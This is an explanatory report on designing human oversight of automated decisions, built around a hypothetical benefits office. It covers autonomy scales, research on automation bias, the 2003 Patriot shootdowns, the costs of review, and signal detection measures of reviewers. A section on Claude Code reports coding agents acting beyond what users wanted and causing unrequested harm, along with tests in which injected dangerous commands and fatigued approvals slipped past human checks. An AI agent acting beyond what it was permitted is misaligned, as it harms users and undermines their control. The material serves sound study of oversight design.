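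These levels are useful mainly because they specify who must watch the road. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, cites them as an example of how a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. But people who are required to watch the road may not do so. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly automated driving as mixed, with some studies recording a marked increase in glances away from the road.

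Software agents, which carry out tasks of many steps such as searching the web and editing files, need a different scale because their users rarely have one continuous thing to watch. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role:

1. **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator.** Both plan and do parts of the work. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
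3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences. She can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
4. **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants to take a consequential action.
5. **Observer.** The user can read the activity log, and her only control is an emergency off-switch.

Both scales describe the person's job rather than how capable the machine is. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision and does not have to rise with each new model, because a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent with access to the payment system could do a great deal of damage even if it often asked for approval,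 whereas one that can use only a calculator might do little even if it ran all day without supervision.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) places the five user roles next to an earlier scale that names the AI's role instead. On the earlier scale, a "consultant" is an AI that helps when a person calls on it, while for Feng and colleagues the consultant is the person. Two departments could therefore agree on a "consultant-level" system and mean nearly opposite things. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent, so an "approver" could be software. A deployer that wants human oversight has to state in writing that the approver is a person. Neither scale includes a role for the claimant, though the system affects her at every level.

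If the benefits office chose the approver level, its reviewers would see only the claims that the system could not resolve or had flagged as consequential. Wrongful refusals that the system classified as routine would be sent without review. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem, since an agent may be unable to tell reliably which actions are consequential. They also ask how to prevent disengaged users from approving whatever the agent proposes.

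### What delegation costs when the system fails

More delegation usually improves results while the system works and worsens them when it fails. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. DOA stands for degree of automation, and the lumberjack effect is the idea that taller trees fall harder. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. The meta-analysts ranked these conditions from less to more automated and calculated how closely the ranking correlated with people's results. A correlation of +1 would mean that more automation always went with better results, and −1 always with worse ones.

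The average correlation between the amount of automation and performance was +0.51 while the automation worked, and −0.34 after it had broken down and people had to do the task by hand. People with more automation also tended to know less about what was going on, though the experiments had conflicting results on this.

The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose the action, with correlations of +0.68 and −0.90. Only some of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure is based on very few experiments, but there is a plausible reason for it. A person who has to choose an action must first work out what is happening. If the machine chooses, she can skip that work, but then she has to start from nothing when the machine fails. For example, a benefits reviewer who sees an average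 income of €1,400 still has to find the rule and apply it, while a reviewer who sees "refuse" only has to agree.

In the 2014 results, every increase in delegation seemed to bring some risk, and the researchers found no level below which the benefits came without it. This is also evidence against the popular advice to choose a medium level. The researchers recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a breakdown would be serious.

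In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that any of this applies to complex work. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and that those four show little sign of a consistent pattern. They then tested the trade-off with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) that they found no support for it. On their measure, operators' awareness of the situation even improved with more automation.

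Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim, because a valve in the plant failed while the automated system guiding the operators kept working. A working system could be expected to help with a broken valve. They also objected that the awareness measure captured which readings the operators considered important rather than whether they knew the current values. The operators' own ratings did fit the trade-off. But Wickens and colleagues conceded that the 2014 analysis had lacked studies of real operators, and called its application to real workplaces an open issue. Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

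The objection about the valve seems decisive against the simulator study, but evidence from real workplaces is still missing. The trade-off is therefore a good reason for caution, though we can't use it to reliably predict what will happen in a particular office. In a lecture for NASA, Wickens adds that the loss is smaller when people can see what the automation is doing.

### When people and AI do worse together

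Keeping a person in charge of the decision can also reduce accuracy when the system is working properly. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reported differences between averages in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). An employer who only compares staff with and without the tool could therefore see an improvement and never find out that the tool would have done better alone.

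The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People classified images of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

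Combinations also reduced performance when the task was to choose among fixed options (g = −0.27), as in a claims decision. They seemed to improve it when people had to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

These experiments were mostly about older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022–23 alone showed no overall effect. But the loss has reappeared in newer work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted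 the numbers, and the authors checked only small samples, so some errors probably remain. Results also varied greatly between experiments.

In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation, and other features of those experiments might explain it. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a division in advance, too few to establish a gain. Still, the newer finding suggests dividing the work at the benefits office according to what people and the system each do well. The system could calculate average income from twelve payslips, and a caseworker could judge whether a claimant had a good reason for filing late.

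The 2014 analysis supports leaving the choice of action to people so that they can cope with a breakdown, but the later analyses suggest that people with the final say will make some decisions worse if the system is better than they are. Which concern matters more depends on the work. A pilot has to act within seconds of a breakdown, whereas the benefits office can let claims wait for a few days, so the accuracy of everyday decisions should matter more there.

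But average accuracy treats a wrongful refusal and a small overpayment as equal mistakes. Before deciding how much to delegate, the office could ask its reviewers to decide a few hundred old claims without seeing the system's recommendations, then compare their results with those of the system alone and of the two together. If it also counted wrongful refusals separately, it would know which decisions to keep for people.

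### The case against a single scale

Jamieson and Skraaning's deeper objection to scales, beyond the shortage of evidence, is that a single scale cannot describe the many automated functions that people combine as the situation requires. They cite a US government report on flight decks, which says that several airlines trained pilots with strict levels of automation and later gave them up. Pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, so the combinations did not fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody did. Even the 2016 edition of the SAE scale left out automatic emergency braking, although this feature controls the car's speed.

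A scale also leaves out how people and machines should work together. When Jamieson and Skraaning were designing highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation, and they found no useful guidance in research on levels of automation. In the benefits office, "Level 5" similarly leaves open whether a reviewer may phone the claimant, and who reads the file when the recommendation and the tax record disagree.

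David Kaber defended the scales by arguing that levels are handy and that researchers have nothing better to give designers. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a lack of alternatives is no reason to trust a model that predicts badly. They are right if an engineer wants to predict how an operator will perform. But a manager who has to pick a level must at least decide whether a letter goes out when nobody answers, and someone else can check that decision later. Without a scale, the office may never decide and may end up with the supplier's default setting. It is best to write down the level first and then add more detail in the same document.

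### Writing the delegation down

A written delegation sets out what the system may do and how the deployer can withdraw that permission. It needs six items, shown in the table for a benefits office that wants to automate simple housing benefit renewals, assuming national law allows it.

| Item | What the benefits office writes |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Fetch payslips and tax records, calculate income, renew a housing benefit at its current rate and send the letter. The system may not refuse, reduce, suspend or reclaim a benefit. In those cases it only drafts a recommendation. |
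| Conditions | The claimant has one employer, her payslips and tax record differ by no more than 5%, and she has reported no change in her household. All other claims go to a caseworker. |
| Limits of amount and time | At most €800 a month per claim and 150 renewals a day. The permission ends after six months unless the office renews it. |
| Reversibility | A caseworker can correct a renewal before the next monthly payment. The office does not reclaim money that it paid through its own mistake. |
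| Who can withdraw it | The head of claims, Ana Novak, or her deputy when she is away. Neither needs the consent of the IT department or the provider. |
| What lowers the level automatically | Six or more wrong renewals in a weekly check of 100, a failure of the link to the tax records, or any change to the model or its tools. The system then only drafts recommendations. |

This office is at level 7 for renewals and level 4 for refusals, so a single level would not describe both. It lets the system act alone only in the claimant's favour because someone wrongly refused can lose her home, while the office can absorb an overpayment. Claimants are unlikely to complain about overpayments, so the office needs the weekly check to find them.

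The limits make it possible to calculate in advance how bad a failure can get. In the first month, at 150 renewals a day and €800 each, a fault that goes unnoticed for a five-day week can affect at most €600,000 of payments. Over 20 working days, the system can handle 3,000 renewals and save 300 of the 1,000 hours spent on review each month.

The rule about changes to the model follows a proposal by Feng and colleagues for "autonomy certificates". An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment, and a change to any of them could invalidate the certificate. An office can adopt the rule without such a body. The office's record of good results comes from the old version of the system, so the new version needs its own record before it gets the same permission.

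The threshold of six errors is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and detecting a rise in the error rate. If 2% of renewals are wrong, as with claims generally, a weekly sample of 100 will contain six or more errors only about once in 65 weeks. If the error rate rises to 10%, the first weekly check will have about a 94% chance of catching it. A smaller rise could go unnoticed for months, and the office would have to check more renewals to find it sooner.

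When the level drops, up to 3,000 claims a month go back to caseworkers. Reviewing that many takes 300 hours, which is more than two full-time jobs. If the office has already cut those jobs, its managers will have a strong reason to raise the threshold instead.

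## Choosing where a person must approve, may veto or reviews afterwards

Once the benefits office has decided what its system may do alone, it must choose where staff will check the system's work. A control point is a fixed place in the process where a person must approve an action, may veto it, or reviews it afterwards. The four usual kinds differ most in what happens when nobody responds. The hours in the table assume 10,000 claims a month and six minutes per reading.

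| Control point | If nobody responds | Harms it suits | Cost of covering every claim | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | The action waits | Irreversible harms, if cases are few enough to read properly | 1,000 hours, and every claimant waits | Reviewers approve out of habit |
| Veto window | The action goes ahead | Frequent actions where waiting also does harm | 1,000 hours, all within the window | The window closes before anyone understands the case |
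| Review afterwards | The action stands | Frequent, small harms that the office can put right | 1,000 hours, or 30 for a sample of 300 | The correction comes too late, or nobody acts on the findings |
| Confirmation by two people | The action waits | Rare, grave and irreversible harms | 2,000 hours, and every claimant waits | The second person relies on the first |

### What each control point costs

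Requiring approval is worth the delay when nobody can undo the action. If the office pays a year's arrears into a fraudster's account, it will probably never recover the money. But the requirement makes every claimant wait, including the 98% whose decisions were right.

A veto window removes the wait, but it works only if someone can read the case before the window closes. Even 24 hours can be too short. If 10,000 claims are spread over 20 working days, 500 decisions arrive each day, and a single reviewer with six and a half hours to read them has 47 seconds for each. If she takes the full six minutes per case, she reads 65 and the other 435 go out unread. The office then checks 13% of its claims, although its written policy describes a veto over all of them.

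When review happens afterwards, nobody has to wait for it, and the office can read a sample instead of every claim. Suppose a fault affects 1% of claims. A random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one affected claim, and a reviewer who catches 60% of errors has about an 84% chance of noticing at least one. The sample does little for individual claimants, since on average it contains only six of the month's 200 errors. Its main use is to reveal faults in the system, so it is wasted if the findings go to someone who cannot get those faults fixed.

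The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match. A second reviewer can catch errors the first misses: if each independently catches 60% of errors, together they miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If the second always agrees with the first, the office pays for two reviews but still misses 40% of errors.

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) cites research showing that people feel less responsible for a task when they share it, which psychologists call social loafing. She suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision, and suspects that users also shift some responsibility to the computer. This is a strong argument against routine double confirmation. For rare cases, the office can still use two reviewers and hide the first one's answer from the second. If it proposes to stop housing benefit in 50 cases a month, two separate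 readings of each case take only ten hours in total.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, later led the Army's work on keeping Patriot operators vigilant. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains that the system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only once an operator approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator vetoes the shot.

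The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Its descent matched Patriot's very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft also did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly planes, probably because of a power fault that its crew could not see. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

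Accounts differ on how the crew controlled the launch. Cummings writes that Patriot operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, reports that the batteries were in automatic mode at the time, but the ministry's summary says the crew launched the missile.

On either account, the crew could make little use of the time. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider airspace. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. The Ministry of Defence found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. A longer window might therefore have saved the aircraft even if the crew had learned nothing new.

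After this, units put their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted to check again before the system could fire. This was in effect an improvised approval step, and it failed too. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so he had unknowingly approved an attack. The first available launcher fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18.

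An operator could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not ending the engagement. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what they were trained to do. He also doubted that they ever knew for certain what they had hit.

Patriot engaged all nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight definite successes and one probable one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With so many friendly aircraft flying, Patriot was likely to misclassify one eventually, even if such errors were very rare. The board found the largely automatic protocol a poor match for these conditions and called for more operator control.

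After the second shootdown, the Air Force tightened control by allowing Patriot units to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave no time for this, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat, though luckily no more missiles came.

When a harm arrives faster than a person can judge it, people have to set in advance the conditions under which the system may act. The British inquiry concluded that the criteria in Patriot's computer should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. People could have worked out those criteria before the war, when they had far more than a minute to think.

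### When a review pays for itself

The benefits office has time to read its claims, but it may not have the nearly eight reviewers needed to read them all. Suppose the system gives each decision a confidence score, and the office sends only the 1,500 claims with the lowest scores to people. Reading these takes 150 hours, slightly more than one reviewer works in a month. If they contain 120 of the 200 errors, 8% of the decisions sent to people are wrong, compared with 0.9% of the rest.

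To decide which claims to review, the office can compare its expected losses with and without a review. Let p be the chance that a decision is wrong and L the loss if a wrong decision is issued. Without a review, the expected loss is p·L.

With a review, the office pays c for the reviewer's time. She catches a share h of the errors (the catch rate), so p·(1 − h)·L of the original loss remains. She also overturns a share f of the right decisions (the needless reversal rate), and each of these mistakes costs M, which adds (1 − p)·f·M. The review pays if the total is lower than p·L, which simplifies to:

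**p·h·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M**

The left side is the loss that the review prevents, and the right side is what it costs in time and new mistakes.

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors and needlessly reverse 1% of right decisions. Either kind of mistake costs €1,000, and six minutes of a reviewer's time costs €5. A review is worth its cost only if the chance of an error exceeds about 2.5%. Reviewing an uncertain claim prevents €48 of losses and costs €14.20, including the risk of a wrong reversal, while reviewing an average claim prevents €12 and costs €14.80. Reviewing only the uncertain claims saves the office and its claimants about €51,000 a month, while reviewing everything costs them €28,000 more than it saves.

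Reading fewer claims also leaves fewer wrong decisions. Reviewers who read the 1,500 uncertain claims correct 72 errors and introduce 14, so 142 wrong decisions remain. If they read all 10,000, they correct 120 and introduce 98, which leaves 178.

The result is sensitive to the rate of needless reversals. For an average claim, these cost €9.80, nearly twice as much as the reviewer's time. If reviewers halved the rate to 0.5%, reading every claim would save slightly more than it costs. An office that wants better results from its reviewers should therefore also teach them when not to change a decision.

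The threshold also depends on the loss from an error. If a wrongful refusal costs the claimant €5,000 because she falls behind on her rent, and the other figures stay the same, the threshold drops to 0.5%. Refusals would then be worth reading even where the system's confidence is highest. The office could set separate thresholds for refusals and awards.

The same reasoning helps with the choice between approval and review afterwards. Approval lets the office prevent the whole €48 of expected loss on an uncertain claim. If the office can still undo nine-tenths of that loss a week later, review afterwards saves €43.20, so approval is better only if the wait costs less than €4.80 per claim. If the harm is permanent, approval is better as long as the wait costs less than €48.

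### Do people do better on the cases the system finds hard?

The office's plan assumes that reviewers catch errors as well on uncertain claims as on ordinary ones. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether people can help where a system is unsure. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 people recruited online answered exam questions and did tasks that involved long texts, fact-finding and spotting deception. The model answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence. The researchers used 40% of the items to tune several rules for choosing between the model's answer and the human one, then tested the rules on the remaining 952.

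The model alone got 68.9% of the test items right, and people alone got 49.9%. The best routing rule got 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points more than the model alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from zero.

Low confidence identified hard items. On 122 of the least certain ones, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7% and people's fell to 28.4%, so sending all of them to people would have made the results worse. Perfectly choosing between the model's answers and people's would have raised accuracy to 53.3%. Choosing by confidence beat both people and the model on these items when the researchers analysed each person's answers separately, but the advantage was not statistically significant when they used the majority answer.

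The rules had little chance to help because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of all items, and the model's confidence did not reliably identify those items. On the deception tasks, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers for the uncertain items. This raised people's accuracy to 38.3%, but the improvement was statistically significant only on items that the model had already answered correctly.

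Online volunteers answering exam questions are a poor stand-in for trained benefits reviewers, who have payslips and can phone the claimant. Other models may also indicate more reliably when their answers are wrong. Still, the study is good reason for the office not to assume that reviewers will catch 60% of errors on its hardest claims.

According to the formula, at an error rate of 8%, review stops being worthwhile if the catch rate falls below about 18% or the needless reversal rate rises above about 4.7%. The reversal rate is probably the greater worry, since a confusing file gives a reviewer more reasons to overturn a correct decision. The office should measure both rates on uncertain claims. It should also check that the system's confidence predicts its accuracy. If it doesn't, the 1,500 claims will contain only about 30 errors, and reviewing them won't be worthwhile.

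Even when routing works, it leaves 80 errors among the 8,500 claims that nobody reads. It never sends a reviewer the claims that the system gets wrong with high confidence, so the office also needs the random sample of 300 confident claims.

### Agents that ask permission for each step

Software agents require many more approvals because a single task can take hundreds of steps. The most detailed public data come from Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs code on a developer's computer. By default, it originally asked the user before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

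Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. These rates alone don't prove that users had stopped reading, since most commands are harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. People may find a plan easier to judge than an isolated command, though they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

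Many users got rid of the approval requests. By June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Asking for approval too often can therefore lead users to remove all the checks, including those on the few commands that could do real damage.

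Users change how they supervise an AI agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for those with around ten sessions.

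Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to active monitoring. That is plausible, but an interruption does not always mean that someone has caught an error. In a sample of interruptions, people stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

The August study measured the catch rate directly. Anthropic had a research vendor give a coding task to 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so these two rates come from different people,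 and fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

A separate AI model that checks commands, which Anthropic calls a classifier, blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands it missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

These figures probably make human approval look worse than it would be in a careful team, because the testers had no projects of their own at stake and Anthropic was testing its own product. Manual approval also did worse in Anthropic's data from real use. Among sessions that its safety checks had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different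 work.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This approach also doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

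The new arrangement, called auto mode, became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August. It replaces a single approval rule with several control points. The agent may read and search files without asking, and it may edit files inside the project because the developer can review and undo those changes later. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including most commands. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over the approvals.

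The classifier did worse on real mistakes. In Anthropic's March evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Most of the misses that the company examined concerned consent. The classifier identified an action as dangerous but treated a vague instruction to tidy up as permission for it. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and that it could leave someone who already checks every action properly worse off. No person approves the actions that the classifier allows, so an office that must have a person's approval can use such a check only in addition to that approval.

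People could still approve the few actions that matter most. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Its own model classified the actions, and half the activity was software development, so the share could be much higher elsewhere. In a workplace with a similar share, a person who approved only irreversible actions would see about one action in 125.

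Suppose the benefits office used an agent that took 40 steps to process each claim. If staff had to approve every step, they would get 400,000 requests a month. At ten seconds each, these would take about 1,100 hours, longer than reading every claim in full would take. The office would do better to ask a reviewer once, before a refusal goes out, and show her the whole file.

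## Helping overseers notice when the system is wrong

A reviewer at the benefits office can correct a wrong refusal only if she notices that it is wrong, however well the office places its control points. She also has to leave correct decisions alone. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying both abilities with signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal, in this case a system error, from background noise.

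### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

The reviewer feels some suspicion about each claim and objects if her suspicion passes a threshold. She tends to be more suspicious of wrong decisions than right ones, but not always, because a right refusal may rest on a messy file and a wrong one may look tidy.

Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong decisions arouse and the average for right ones, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, she cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means that she is reluctant to object. An office can calculate both from her catch rate H and her needless reversal rate F, using standard formulas that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models:

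**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))**

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(5%) is −1.64. The formulas assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong decisions.

A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and reverses 5% of right decisions has a d′ of 1.9. If reviewers like her read all 10,000 claims, they miss 80 of the 200 errors and add 490 new ones, which leaves 570 wrong decisions. The earlier example had the same catch rate but assumed that reviewers reversed only 1% of right decisions, which left 178 wrong decisions.

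A manager who sees these figures may tell the reviewers to object only when they are sure. They then make fewer mistaken objections, but they also catch fewer errors, because the instruction doesn't make them any better at telling when the system is wrong.

| Reviewers | d′ | Errors caught | Right decisions reversed | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 0% | 200 |
| At present | 1.9 | 60% | 5% | 570 |
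| After the manager's instruction | 1.9 | 33% | 1% | 231 |
| With the threshold that minimises mistakes | 1.9 | 14% | 0.1% | 186 |
| With better sensitivity | 2.6 | 60% | 1% | 178 |

The instruction removes most of the damage but still leaves more wrong decisions than no review at all. Even with the best threshold, 186 decisions are wrong, and 173 of those are original errors that reviewers miss. To do better, the office has to raise d′, for example by giving reviewers documents they were missing or teaching them a rule they often misapply.

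The best threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a missed error and a needless reversal are equally harmful, a reviewer should object once she thinks the decision is more likely wrong than right. If missing a wrongful refusal is five times as harmful as a needless reversal, she should object once she thinks the chance of error is above one in six. She can't work out from an instruction to "be careful" which threshold the office wants.

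Experts in a real checking task had lower sensitivity than the reviewers in this example. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the output of an AI system that assesses teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct outputs, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. Reviewers with these rates would leave the benefits office with 1,092 wrong decisions. But about a quarter of the ratings in that comparison concerned planted errors, so the experts had much more reason to object than a benefits reviewer would.

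### Why rare errors are easy to miss

A reviewer with a d′ of 1.9 would make the fewest mistakes by catching 59% of the errors if the system got 20% of claims wrong, but only 14% if it got 2% wrong. Her ability is the same in both cases, but when errors are rare, most of her suspicions are false, so it makes sense to ignore the weaker ones. Reviewers don't calculate this, but they may learn to ignore weak suspicions if their objections keep turning out to be mistaken.

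*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Errors are far more common in most experiments than in a working system, so reviewers in an office will probably catch a smaller share of them than experiments suggest. In the annotation study described below, four of the seven outputs that counted were wrong, while a benefits reviewer sees one wrong decision in 50.

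As Bainbridge warned, passive work makes the problem worse, and checking files can become almost as dull as watching a display. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three psychologists or computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

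### Effort and time

Reviewers also object less when objecting means extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, illustrates this with a randomised experiment on 2,784 people from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed each participant ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that they had chosen but presented as extracted by an AI. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect, and half of them also had to type in the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect.

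Participants who had to type in a correction accepted more wrong figures, as the International AI Safety Report describes, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made participants less willing to reject a figure, without much changing their ability to tell right figures from wrong ones.

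A small burden could therefore reduce the total number of mistakes where the system rarely errs, because most mistakes would then come from reviewers reversing correct decisions. But it would also leave more people wrongly refused. To avoid this, the benefits office could let reviewers overturn a refusal with one click but require a written reason before they overturn an award. Both rules would protect the claimant.

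Participants who took longer caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues cite other research in which people followed an AI's suggestions more closely when they had little time. But more time helps only if reviewers know what to look for. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the rules for what counts as an emission to spot. A reviewer of benefit claims may similarly notice a wrong date of birth but miss that the system has applied the wrong definition of income.

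Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, and they did no better than the rest. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, but money can't make up for not understanding a rule.

### Whether experts do better than volunteers

Many studies of automation bias recruit people online, who have no stake in the result and want to finish quickly. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) attributes much of the bias in earlier studies to this. Four of the studies it reviewed found no automation bias, and all their participants were experts doing tasks that matched their work. A few other studies with similar participants and tasks found only weak evidence of bias.

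Kahn and colleagues also found less bias among people with relevant training. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had attended university and were no older than 25. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

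In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the public switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of all trials and the cadets in 3.9%. In just the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and views of AI.

This doesn't prove that West Point's training made the difference. Nobody assigned people to the academy at random, and the public took part in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets also did much better in the practice rounds, getting 77% right, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to guessing. The adjustment should account for some of this advantage, but probably not all of it.

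Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust automated advice even when it is good. That figure is hard to trust because the number of trials equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer, leaving nothing to change.

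Doctors and nurses did much worse in a task close to their daily work. For *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 clinicians who care for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and a patient may have several at once. Each clinician treated nine patients on paper, three without AI and six with an AI system's predictions, which were potentially misleading for three of the six.

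For the conditions where the AI tended to be wrong, clinicians working alone chose the right treatment 62% of the time. This fell to 50% when they saw the AI's predictions. They gave more unnecessary treatments (55% instead of 40%) and missed more necessary ones (41% instead of 31%). Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians, though Jabbour and colleagues did not design the study to compare these groups.

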